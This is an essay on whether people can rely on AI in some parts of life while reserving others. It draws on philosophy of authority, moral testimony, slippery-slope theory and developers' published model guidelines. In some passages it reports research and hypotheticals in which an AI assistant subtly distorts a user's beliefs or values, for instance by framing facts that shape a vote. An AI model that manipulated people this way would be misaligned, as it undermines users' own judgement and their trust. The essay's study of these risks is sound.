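# Whether people can rely on AI in some parts of life and keep it out of others

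## What partial reliance is and what would count as drift

Partial reliance on AI means letting an AI system settle decisions in some parts of life while keeping it out of others. A person might let a chatbot decide which savings account to open and whether a rash needs a doctor, but never ask it whom to marry, how to vote or whether to pray. Many people who use AI intend some arrangement like this, but it is an open question whether it lasts. Their reliance might stay within the limits they set, spread to nearly every part of life, or shrink as the AI's mistakes accumulate.

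Older sources of advice mostly served one part of life each. A satellite navigator gives directions, and clients expect an accountant to advise them on money, not faith. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about tax, symptoms, grief and scripture in the same window, so any boundary has to come from the person. Many people are in that position. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, cites a 2025 figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

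### Consultation, delegation and surrender of judgement

A *domain* is a part of life, such as money, health, friendships or faith, in which a person repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. The boundaries are imprecise (lending money to a brother belongs to at least two domains), but most people could list their own domains.

Ruth, an invented patient, is offered a choice between surgery and physiotherapy for a damaged knee. She asks an AI assistant what each involves and what she should ask the surgeon. Then she weighs the answers against her job and her dislike of hospitals, and chooses physiotherapy. This is *consultation*, which means asking an AI for information or suggestions and making the decision oneself. If she instead typed in the details, asked which treatment to have, read "physiotherapy" and booked it, she would have *delegated*, because the AI's answer would stand as the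 decision. She gets physiotherapy in both cases, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether she had consulted or delegated. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) makes the same distinction, saying that someone who consults keeps full control of the final decision, while someone who delegates transfers the authority to make it.

Over the following year Ruth faces choices about a sleeping pill, a scan and a change of diet. Each time she asks the assistant and does what it recommends, without considering whether the advice fits her or whether she should have handed over the question. This standing disposition to delegate health decisions without weighing them herself is *surrender of judgement*. One delegated decision is poor evidence of it, since a tired person may hand over one choice and think hard about the next. Surrender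 is not foolish by definition; plenty of people treat a trusted doctor this way. Whether someone can surrender their judgement in one domain and keep it in the rest is a question for the philosophy of authority.

Consulting and delegating are hard to separate in real conversations. Ruth might ask twenty questions, reject two suggestions and still finish with a plan whose every step came from the assistant. Biswas and colleagues describe such exchanges as a series of small decisions with no single transfer of control. They excluded these exchanges from their experiment, where participants could only accept the AI's output or act alone. Any figure for "delegation" therefore depends on how a researcher separates it from consulting.

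A *reserved domain* is one that a person intends to keep free of AI influence. Someone who has never thought of asking a chatbot about God has not reserved religion, because they never intended to keep AI out of it. Consulting AI can breach a reserved domain, even if the person delegates nothing to it. Partial reliance, in the strict sense, means surrendering judgement to AI in some domains while keeping at least one reserved. Its opposite is *total dependence*, the end state in which no reserved domain is left and the person could not readily restore one. A person who uses AI for everything but could stop next week if she chose is not totally dependent.

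### Five domains, one year later

Suppose someone could count the share of decisions Ruth delegates in each of five domains. Today she delegates 80 per cent in money, where she no longer weighs the cases at all, 60 per cent in health and 20 per cent in friendships. She delegates none in politics or faith, and intends to keep it that way. The table gives today's shares and four possible sets of shares a year from now, all in per cent.

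| Domain | Today | Stable | Deepening | Widening | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 80 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| Health | 60 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| Friendships | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Faith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain average | 32 | 32 | 44 | 44 | 16 |

*Deepening* is growth in reliance within domains already open to AI, and *widening* is its spread to new ones. An average across domains does not show which has happened. In Ruth's example, the average rises from 32 to 44 in both cases, although her reserved domains are intact after deepening and AI has entered all of them after widening.

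Counting decisions makes the problem worse, because people make more decisions in some domains than in others. Suppose Ruth makes 100 decisions a month: 50 about money, 10 about health, 30 about friends, 8 about politics and 2 about faith. She now delegates 52 of them. Deepening would raise that number to 68, while widening would raise it only to about 56. A researcher who saw only her total use would notice the deepening but might well dismiss the widening as noise, even though widening is what Ruth set out to avoid. People may make few decisions in the domains they most want to protect.

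The shares also don't count advice. If Ruth asked an assistant about politics every evening and then made up her own mind, her share for politics would stay at zero, even though politics would no longer be a reserved domain. The widening column meets at most one half of the definition of total dependence, because it doesn't show whether she could go back to keeping AI out of politics and faith.

### Why growth alone is not drift

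Relying on AI more after a year can be a good thing. Suppose Ruth often has to judge whether a symptom needs a doctor, and she is right 75 times out of 100 on her own. Last year's AI assistant was right 70 times, so it made sense for her to decide for herself. This year's is right 90 times. If she keeps deciding alone, she will make 25 mistakes in every 100 decisions when she could make 10, so it is sensible for her to hand more of them over.

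She may lose some skill. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a loss is often harmless, as with someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. On their account, the loss does damage when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on it. They argue that deference can be harmless too, as when children defer to their parents or adults choose to put themselves under someone else's authority.

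The arithmetic about symptoms works because someone can eventually check who was right. No one can check in the same way whether Ruth should forgive a friend, and she might want to make that choice herself even if she believed an AI would choose better. So a test for bad growth in reliance has to consider what she wants for her own life as well as how accurate the system is.

*Drift* is growth in reliance that the person did not decide on and would not endorse on reflection. If Ruth decides in January to hand over all her investing to AI and regrets it by June, she has made a mistake, but she has not drifted. If her use of AI for health grew without her deciding on it, and she looks at the figures and finds them about right, she has not drifted either. She has drifted if her reliance on AI for politics grew from zero to 40 per cent without her deciding on it, and she is dismayed to see the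 figure.

"On reflection" refers to what Ruth would say if she had time to think and knew the relevant facts, including how often she delegates and how good the answers have been, rather than what she would say in the moment. Evidence from Claude conversations suggests that the two judgments can differ. Sharma and colleagues examined ratings that Claude.ai users gave between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that the researchers' method flagged for a moderate or severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Elsewhere in the data, the researchers found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, in words such as "it wasn't me". The researchers analyzed single transcripts and did not follow users over time, so they cannot establish that the same people who approved later had regrets.

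### How the developers word the rule

Anthropic has adopted the endorsement test almost as it stands here. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It states: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." In Anthropic's example, reliance is fine for a user who wants some code written and doesn't want to learn how to write it. It is not fine if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is against their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

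In a separate passage, Anthropic compares healthy dependence on AI to dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people trust without checking every claim. It adds the condition that this trust should respond to how reliable the source is. Ruth's growing use of the assistant for symptoms would meet that condition if she relied on it more because it had improved, but not if she would have done so anyway.

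OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organises the document around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Read strictly, this standard differs from Anthropic's, since a person may happily endorse losing an ability.

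The Spec also discusses reflection, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI's example is that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model may raise the point and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as "a decision the user has already made". Under this wording, the user has to endorse the conclusion themselves. Anthropic's rule relies more on Claude's inference about what a person would endorse, though Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives.

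OpenAI has used other standards. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the Spec before the October revision, commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Search Engine Journal reported that in October 2025 the company defined "emotional reliance" as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. An outsider can look for such signs without guessing at anyone's reflective views, but the definition covers much less. Ruth could delegate 40 per cent of her political choices without unhealthy attachment or trouble in her daily life.

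All of this is evidence of what the companies intend. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about its current models and the revised Spec.

Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction overrides an earlier one, which limits how firmly a person can reserve a domain. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later just asks for a cake, the model checks first, but if the user says to order it despite the earlier instruction, the model orders it. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more tightly. By the same logic, if Ruth told the assistant to keep out of her politics and later asked for political help, it would remind her of the instruction but help if she insisted.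 The rule favors what Ruth wants now over what she decided last January, and it is not obvious that her judgment is better now.

### When reliance changes the judge

The endorsement test can fail because people assess their reliance after it may have changed what they value and what they can see. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The person discusses it with an AI, comes under pressure without noticing, and ends up believing that economic need should come before the forest. If asked later, they may well stand by the decision, because they would be judging it by the values they took from the conversation.

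Ruth's case is similar if, a year on, she delegates 20 per cent of her decisions about faith and says she is content. Perhaps she has learned that some of these questions were less personal than she had thought. Or she may have lost her sense of why she kept them apart. She would say she was content in either case. Her competence may have changed along with her values. After years of delegating health decisions, she might be unable to tell an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such distortions can compound, potentially without the person realizing it, and compare this to people losing themselves in a relationship for decades. They argue for this but did not measure it.

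The test still has some value. Marriage, education and religious conversion also change what people endorse, and few people would dismiss every convert's approval. How much Ruth's approval counts depends on how the change came about, and there are partial ways of finding out. She could write down her limits in advance and later compare them with what she accepts, although she would be writing them without knowing how good the systems would become, and letting them overrule her later views would leave no room for learning. She could go without AI for a month and then judge, which removes the daily influence but perhaps not the habits of thought. Or someone could check whether her trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy. That works for money and health but gives almost no help with faith, where there is no agreed measure of accuracy. If these checks support what she says now, her endorsement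 deserves a good deal of weight. If they don't, calling the change drift will involve a judgement about which Ruth to believe.

The first of three questions is whether using AI in one domain raises its use in another. This effect is called a *spillover*, and without it, the spread of reliance to new domains would need some other cause. Biswas and colleagues offer an early hint. Their 240 participants worked through three tasks with a simulated AI, and those who estimated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. But the experiment had just 30 trials per person, on grammar, travel plans and questions about images, and nobody was trying to keep AI out of any domain.

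Finding out whether people notice their reliance growing requires measuring both what a person does and what she believes she does, and neither a survey nor a usage log alone provides both. It also matters whether people can go back. Someone who notices that her reliance on AI for politics has reached 40 per cent and returns it to zero within a week has had a lapse and is far from total dependence. The slippery-slope argument, that giving up one domain to AI leads step by step to giving up all of them, holds only if reliance spreads between domains and most people either don't notice or can't go back.

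## Whether judgement can be surrendered in one domain only

Partial reliance on AI is possible only if people can surrender judgement in one domain without surrendering it in all of them. Philosophers worked on this problem long before chatbots, because citizens, patients and religious believers also let others decide some matters for them but not all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which supports the view that people can surrender judgement in some domains and keep it in others.

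### Authority over one person in one matter

On Raz's account, advice gives a person one more reason to weigh, but someone who accepts an authority's directive acts on it instead of on the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh for her. Raz calls this *pre-emption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that he joins it to two other claims. The first is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The second is that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that a person would act better on those reasons by following its directives than by trying to follow the reasons herself.

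A person can do better by setting their own view aside than by counting it alongside the authority's. Ruth judges her symptoms correctly 75 times in 100, and the assistant judges them correctly 90 times. If they are both right in 70 cases and both wrong in 5, they disagree about the other 25, and the assistant is right in 20 of those. Ruth gets 90 right if she always follows it. If she overrules it in 10 of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones it got wrong, she can expect to get only 84 right. Overruling it helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does so.

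Raz allows for objections like that. Someone who adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, can see at once that a whole-number total is wrong, but could miss an error of several thousand unless they did the sum again. So people can watch for clear mistakes without reviewing every answer. Ruth could overrule an assistant that had mixed up her age with her mother's, and otherwise keep following it.

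The justification compares one person with one authority on one matter, so it doesn't automatically extend to other people or other matters. Raz's example is a pharmacologist who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, though she may be on much else. If Ruth's sister is a doctor who would be right about 95 symptoms in 100, she has no reason to defer to an assistant that Ruth does well to follow. The assistant's record on symptoms also gives neither sister a reason to follow it on marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of justification "piece-meal", and Raz used it to question states' claim to authority over any subject they choose to regulate.

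Raz's *independence condition*, as Kirby (2017) sets it out in *The Service Conception*, limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose, but it might still be better for him to choose his own. On this view, Ruth can consistently surrender her judgement about symptoms to an AI system and keep her judgement about friendships, even if the system would do better at both.

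Raz was writing about authorities that impose duties, and no one has a duty to obey a chatbot. The philosopher Stephen Darwall made a similar objection to Raz's account. A client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but she doesn't answer to the adviser if she ignores them. This objection matters more for governments than for AI. Owens observes in *What Is the Problem with Authority* that people let a friend or a doctor decide for them when nobody has given an order. Raz's account of when it makes sense to stop weighing reasons for oneself still applies to AI, without the duty to obey.

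In *On the Concept of Authority in Political Philosophy*, which Raz reprinted in a 1990 collection, Richard Friedman wrote that people who accept an authority surrender their judgement, in that they don't make their compliance depend on their own examination of what it tells them to do. He distinguished being *in* authority, as a judge or a referee is, from being *an* authority, as an expert is. An employee can follow a manager's instruction while still thinking it foolish, but deferring to an expert involves coming to believe what the expert believes. An AI assistant holds no office, so it is at most an authority in the expert's sense, and Ruth keeps the beliefs she takes from it about money or health when she turns to something else.

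### Believing on authority

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief. She argues that when a person realises that an authority believes something, the rational response is to adopt the belief and let it replace her own earlier reasons on the question. Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, describes its starting point as a self-reflective person asking how to get beliefs that she would accept on reflection. Authority in Zagzebski's account is also limited: according to McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, her first cases are about trusting another person's way of forming beliefs "in a particular domain" more than one's own.

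Christoph Jäger calls this a "Hobbesian approach" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), and argues that it has problematic results. It is awkward when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose Ruth has worked out from her payslips that she is paying too much tax, and the assistant tells her the same. If its opinion replaces her reasons, her belief now rests on that opinion instead of on the payslips, which she understood. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace theirs. Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a narrower form of Zagzebski's thesis, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases.

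Neither view rules out surrendering judgement in one domain and keeping it in another. If Jäger is right, people who surrender their judgement are often making a mistake, but they can make that mistake about tax without making it about God. The dispute matters more for what they could do later, because someone who has kept her own reasons can notice when the AI's answer stops fitting them, and can go back to them if she wants to decide for herself again.

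### How influence reaches a reserved domain

A person who defers to an AI only on health may still be influenced by it in other domains, because domains share facts, money and time, and any of these can carry influence across. This can happen even if the person's trust in the AI doesn't spread. Ruth might trust the assistant only on money and health for the rest of her life, and its answers could still shape how she votes.

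Someone who keeps AI out of her value judgements may still rely on it for the facts she applies them to. Ruth's council proposes to close a library and spend the money on home care for elderly people. She keeps AI out of her voting, so she decides for herself that she would accept the closure if at least 50 more people got care. But she gets her local news from the assistant, and its summary gives the number as 80. She votes for the councillors who back the plan. If the summary had given the number as 30, she would have voted against them with the same values. In one version of Sharma and colleagues' forest example, the AI distorts the person's beliefs rather than their values by leading them to think the forest is degraded scrubland.

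A defender of the division can answer that no voter has ever collected all the facts alone. Ruth's parents got theirs from a newspaper, and no one concluded that the editor had decided their votes. Ruth chose the threshold of 50 herself, and she can check the council's papers for the number.

I think this answer works for the facts she knows she is relying on, but less well for those she never hears about. If the summary leaves out that the library runs the town's only adult reading class, she has no figure to check and never considers how much the class matters to her. How much judgement she has given away therefore depends on the issue. Two people can agree on every fact about assisted dying and still vote on opposite sides, so AI-supplied facts may settle little there. But support for a flood barrier may depend almost entirely on a forecast.

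**Choices in one domain limit the options in another.** Ruth's household takes home £3,600 a month, and she lets an AI assistant set the budget. It caps rent at 30 per cent, or £1,080. Flats near her mother and her church cost £1,300, so she never views one. The assistant gave her no advice about family or faith, but she will see less of her mother and may stop going to that church. A cap of 37 per cent would have included those flats. The right cap depended on how much she wanted to live near her mother as well as on her finances.

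The effect matters on Raz's own theory because, as Kirby notes, Raz thinks that autonomous people partly create their own moral world through their projects and relationships, and that they need a range of diverse and valuable options to do it. Ruth could make every choice about her family herself and still have few such options left.

But employers and landlords also narrow people's options, and someone who picks from the flats that remain is still making a choice. Ruth can also decide first that she will live within twenty minutes of her mother, and then have the assistant budget around that. Raz's theory allows for this, because a directive may displace only some reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that another method would be more efficient, but not the objection that the work is dangerous. The assistant's budget could likewise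 settle the financial reasons and leave the family ones to Ruth. This requires her to see beforehand that the budget affects her family. She probably would with rent, but if a pension plan assumed she would work until 68, she might not think of the grandchildren she had hoped to look after.

**Relying on AI in only some domains requires someone to decide which domain each question belongs to.** Ruth's father can no longer live alone. Paying for a care home is a question about money, his safety is a question about health, and whether he should move in with her is a question about what a daughter owes. If she describes the whole problem to an AI assistant and it replies with a comparison of costs, it has in effect treated the matter as financial. If she asks it whether she should decide this herself, she has delegated to it the choice of where to rely on AI.

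Raz replies to a general worry of this kind that people who follow an authority still rely on themselves in the end, because they use their own judgement to recognise it. Kirby asks whether Raz's theory requires them to recognise it. Some passages suggest that a person is subject to an authority only if they reliably believe it is legitimate, while others suggest that this belief isn't necessary. Only the first reading supports the claim about self-reliance. Even on that reading, the person needs a way to find out whether the authority is legitimate, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the condition for what it requires people to know. Ruth can compare some of the assistant's health answers with later diagnoses, but she has no similar record of how well it identifies which questions she should hand over and which she should keep.

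It would help her to treat any question that might belong to a reserved domain as reserved, because she would then not need the assistant to decide doubtful cases. But so many decisions about money also concern family that she may end up making most of them herself. The rule also works only if she notices the doubt, and a person who no longer thinks about her finances at all is unlikely to notice when a financial decision concerns her father.

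### Whether moral questions are different

Many people would keep moral questions for their own judgement before any others. Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist philosopher, argued in 1970 that rational people have a duty to act on their own moral assessment every time they act, so obeying anyone regardless of the merits is wrong. Since few decisions have no moral side, this duty would rule out surrendering judgement about a budget as well as a vote. Raz answers that insisting on one's own assessment can itself be immoral if it leads one to act worse.

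Alison Hills makes a more limited case in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong, and believes her without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and work out what follows for slightly different cases, such as eggs or leather. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

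Sarah McGrath calls it *pure moral deference* when someone who already has the relevant non-moral facts takes a moral view on another person's word. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), she asks why this seems odd when deferring about most other things does not. In later work she explores one explanation, that people can't check moral experts independently. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no comparable way to score somebody's moral judgements. Ruth could test an assistant on moral cases where she is already certain, but that would measure how often it agrees with her. She would learn little about the cases where they differ, which are the ones where deferring would change what she does.

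Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that relying on others is no more problematic in morality than elsewhere. People ask friends for moral advice all the time, often for good reasons. Someone furious with her brother may know that she can't judge fairly what she owes him, and a calmer friend may judge it better. If taking the friend's word is sensible, Eleanor's case may seem odd because of its details, such as her not bothering to think.

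Together, these arguments justify more than unease about delegating moral questions to AI, but less than a ban. Hills gives people a reason to want understanding, and to consult on moral questions rather than delegate them. An assistant that explained the arguments about meat could improve Eleanor's understanding. But when a wrong decision would seriously hurt someone else, that person's interest in a right decision may outweigh Eleanor's interest in understanding it. McGrath's point about checking applies more strongly to AI than to a friend, because a friend's conduct over twenty years is at least some evidence of her judgement, and few people have anything like it for a system that its developer replaces every few months.

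None of this covers everything people want to keep away from AI. Whom to marry is mostly not a moral question, and Raz's independence condition explains better than Hills does why people want to decide it themselves. The encyclopedia gives the example of a present for a parent, where choosing it oneself may matter more than choosing the best one. Faith is harder to classify. A believer who follows her priest's rulings without weighing them, but won't ask a chatbot about God, isn't protecting her own judgement. She may think that the priest holds an office, which in Friedman's terms puts him "in authority", or that religious guidance has to come from someone who shares the faith. Making the AI more accurate wouldn't address either reason.

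### What a person can reserve

Ruth can keep AI verdicts out of a domain. She can decline to ask an assistant how to vote or whether to forgive a friend, and if it gives an opinion unasked, she can reconsider the question without relying on that opinion. This takes some discipline, especially when a description contains a verdict, such as a summary that calls one candidate's plan "the responsible option". But she doesn't need anyone else's cooperation, and nothing in the arguments about facts, options and sorting suggests that it's impossible.

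Ruth can go further and stop consulting AI on politics altogether, reading the council's papers and a local newspaper instead. This would take more time and cut off most of the direct influence, but indirect influence would remain. Sharma and colleagues cite a report that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches. Ruth's newspaper may quote those speeches, and the friend she argues with about politics may have consulted a chatbot. To avoid this influence, she would have to know how everyone around her had formed their views.

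A person who tries to keep a domain free of AI influence can succeed only in part, and how far depends on what she counts as influence. Ruth can keep AI out of her politics in the sense that she continues to make the decisions herself. But if influence includes every fact and option that an AI system helped to shape, AI had probably influenced her politics before she first opened the app.

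## The slippery-slope argument, premise by premise

In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) tells a short story, "The Whispering Earring", about an earring that whispers advice to its wearer and is never wrong. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it and goes on to advise on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it also advises on bedtimes and breakfasts. In the end it speaks in hisses and clicks that stand for single muscle movements, which the wearer carries out by reflex.

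None of the earring's 274 recorded wearers is known to have regretted following its advice, and most end up rich and much loved. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning, has wasted away. A visiting sage talks to the earring for two hours and then advises the city to lock it in its deepest vault.

These wearers seem to pass the endorsement test, since none of them regretted their reliance. Readers disagree about whether the wearers lost anything. One commented in 2012 that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life. Alexander asked in reply whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and lived much the same life, only better.

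The argument resumed in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, where the user Dentosal posted *sadly the whispering earring*, about using Claude as a diary for a couple of months. One commenter argued that the earring's wearers survive. He reasoned that since they still behave like themselves after their brains have wasted away, the earring must be storing their memories and personalities. He compared it to the stimulants he takes for ADHD, which help him pursue goals he already had. Another commenter replied that the earring would keep wearers behaving like themselves only as long as that made them happiest, and that people whose muscles it controlled might not notice when it stopped doing so.

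The story can't settle this, because Alexander doesn't say whether anyone's personality changed. It also takes for granted that advice on a few large matters grows into control of everything, which is the point that matters most for partial reliance. A third commenter on Dentosal's post doubted that a good earring would take over more than its wearer wanted. In 2012, one of Alexander's readers said he would wear the earring for a day or two a week, and take it off for a month if it told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for. Alexander doesn't describe any wearer who tried this, so the story offers no evidence that it would fail.

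### Blurred boundaries and causes

A slippery-slope argument opposes an acceptable step because of where it may lead. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that anyone making the argument concedes that the "instant case" is harmless in itself and that people can tell it apart from the "danger case" the arguer fears. Theorists of argument generally treat the argument as a fallacy, as Corner, Hahn and Oaksford note in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, but people often use and accept it.

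One version of the argument is about concepts. Ruth asks the assistant when the clinic opens, then which clinic to choose, then whether a lump needs a doctor, then whether to tell her sister, then what she owes her sister. Each question resembles the one before, and it is hard to say where health ended and family began. The ancient puzzle of the heap has the same form, since removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

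The other version is the causal claim that each step makes the next more likely. Either version can be true without the other. People know whether they have smoked a first cigarette, but smoking it can still lead to a second. Driving at 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 30, but most drivers who accept this don't end up driving at 100.

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, divided the arguments differently. A *horrible result* argument objects to what is at the bottom of the slope. Opponents of embryo research, for example, predict that a short time limit on experiments will be extended until scientists are experimenting on developed embryos. An *arbitrary result* argument objects to the slope itself, because any stopping place on it would be arbitrary. Someone who warns Ruth that she will end up asking an AI whether to pray is making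 the first kind of argument. Someone who says she has no good reason for asking it about her knee but not about her sister is making the second. Ruth could agree with the second argument and still carry on as before.

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, counted four types of slippery slope. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman list them in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) as the heap argument, the argument from precedent, the causal argument and a full version that combines the three. When Rizzo and Whitman say that accepting one argument tends to lead to accepting another, they mean that the second becomes more likely to be accepted, not that its acceptance is inevitable or even highly likely. By that standard, a critic of partial reliance has to show only that handing over her money decisions makes Ruth noticeably more likely to end up totally dependent.

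Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, separates political, legal and logical versions from a psychological one, in which people are unlikely to stop after the first step because of the kind of creatures they are. The argument about a single person and an AI is mostly of this psychological kind. It has four premises:

1. Using AI in one domain makes a person likelier to use it in another.
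2. No stopping point short of total dependence is stable.
3. Each step looks acceptable when the person takes it.
4. The person's ability to stop declines along the way.

If only the fourth premise were false, Ruth might still slide a long way, but she could climb back.

### From one domain to the next

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), gives the most detailed account of how one step leads to another, though it is about laws. Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision that a person finds appealing materially increases the chance that *other people* will bring about something that person opposes. He considers the reply that people who can stop now will be able to stop later, and answers that a different "we" will be deciding then.

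Ruth doesn't have to worry about what other voters will do. To apply Volokh's account to her, we have to treat Ruth a year from now as a partly different decision-maker, who may face different costs, hold different attitudes or be less attentive. That seems fair. Some of his mechanisms, such as the growth of new lobbies, require a whole society, but three of them can work within one person.

**The first step can make the second one cheaper.** Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras. Twenty per cent of the public want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. But 30 per cent of each of the last two groups think any system costs too much. The full system would therefore get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while plain cameras would get 56 per cent and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection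 about cost disappears, and 60 per cent vote to add face recognition, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

Ruth might spend three hours connecting an assistant to her bank account, calendar and messages so that it can run her budget. She would have spent ten minutes at most setting up help with her friendships, but now that the assistant is connected, she can get that help in ten seconds. Developers can reduce the effort further without her doing anything. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, the analyst Daniel Rasmus describes AI sliding into the background as "ambient features" that suggest, summarise and draft. This is opinion rather than evidence, but anyone whose email program has offered to write a reply to a friend will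 recognise the description.

**The first step can also change attitudes.** Volokh thinks that people often treat a law's existence as evidence that the law is good, and that this can be reasonable when they have no time to look into it. What they support next depends on the lesson they draw. Some people will infer from red-light cameras that the police may photograph lawbreakers. Others will infer that the police may record anything that happens in public, and only this broader lesson supports cameras on every street.

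After a year of good health advice, Ruth could likewise conclude that the assistant is reliable on questions where somebody eventually finds out the answer, or that it knows better than she does. Only the second conclusion gives her a reason to ask it about her sister, and she may not notice which one she has drawn.

She may also be wrong about how well the first step went. Volokh describes voters who credit a new law with a fall in crime that had another cause, and then support a tougher version. Dentosal nearly made the same mistake but caught it. After starting the diary with Claude, Dentosal got long-postponed tasks done and spent less time on video games. But it was spring, and Dentosal usually has a burst of energy from March and a small burnout in mid-May. Someone who forgot about previous springs might give Claude all the credit and hand more over to it.

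None of this shows that the effect reaches reserved domains. Making AI easier to use matters only where inconvenience was keeping it out. Ruth has other reasons for keeping AI out of her faith, so saving her some typing removes no barrier. Volokh himself conjectures that attitudes shift most easily where people don't already feel strongly, and people tend to feel strongly about the domains they reserve. He also allows that one decision can make another less likely. Dentosal reports that handing work tasks to Claude freed hours "to actually think with", and a person could use that time to decide more things for herself.

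The first premise is therefore most plausible for domains where a person has never thought of using AI. For domains the person has deliberately kept AI out of, the premise needs evidence that trust or habit spreads past a limit the person cares about. Biswas and colleagues found that estimates of an AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next, but their experiment included no such limit.

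### Whether a line can hold

Blurred concepts could affect which cases a person counts as the same kind, though they don't by themselves make anyone go from one case to the next. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, found only a few lines of empirical work on the psychology of slippery-slope thinking. The most useful here is by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, who reported three experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011). They argue that some slopes have an objective basis, because putting one item into a category makes people more likely to put similar items there too.

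In one of the team's studies, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University read about a government that protects land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Places with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, and places with 224 and 259 had. The students also read about a fifth place, which had 194 species in one version and 218 in the other. Half of the students then judged whether a place with 179 species should qualify. Eleven of the 15 who had read about the place with 194 species said yes, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the place with 218.

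The distances between the numbers explain the result. A place with 179 species has 30 more than the nearest place that failed and 39 fewer than a place with 218, so it seemed to belong with the failures. Adding an intermediate example with 194 species, only 15 more than 179, was enough to make it seem to belong on the other side.

The remaining 30 students rated a slippery-slope argument about the same places, which said that protecting the first would lead to protecting the second. They found it more convincing when the places were similar, giving it an average rating of 4, compared with 2.6 when the places were less similar. So the similarity that influenced the other students' judgements also influenced how convincing people found the slippery-slope argument.

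A follow-up study comes closer to testing drift, because it checked whether the same person's boundary moves. Forty students judged the place with 179 species twice, first after learning that a place with 218 had qualified and then after learning that one with 194 had qualified too. The share who said yes rose from a minority to half, and everyone who said yes the first time did so again.

If this carries over to AI, Ruth's idea of what is "too personal to ask about" could shift in the same way. She might let the assistant suggest a birthday present for a friend, then ask it how to word an apology, and then ask whether to apologise at all, because each request seems similar enough to the last. But the students spent a few minutes sorting land they had no stake in, and half of them still said no at the end. Unlike the students, someone who has decided to keep AI out of her friendships has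 a reason to resist the shift.

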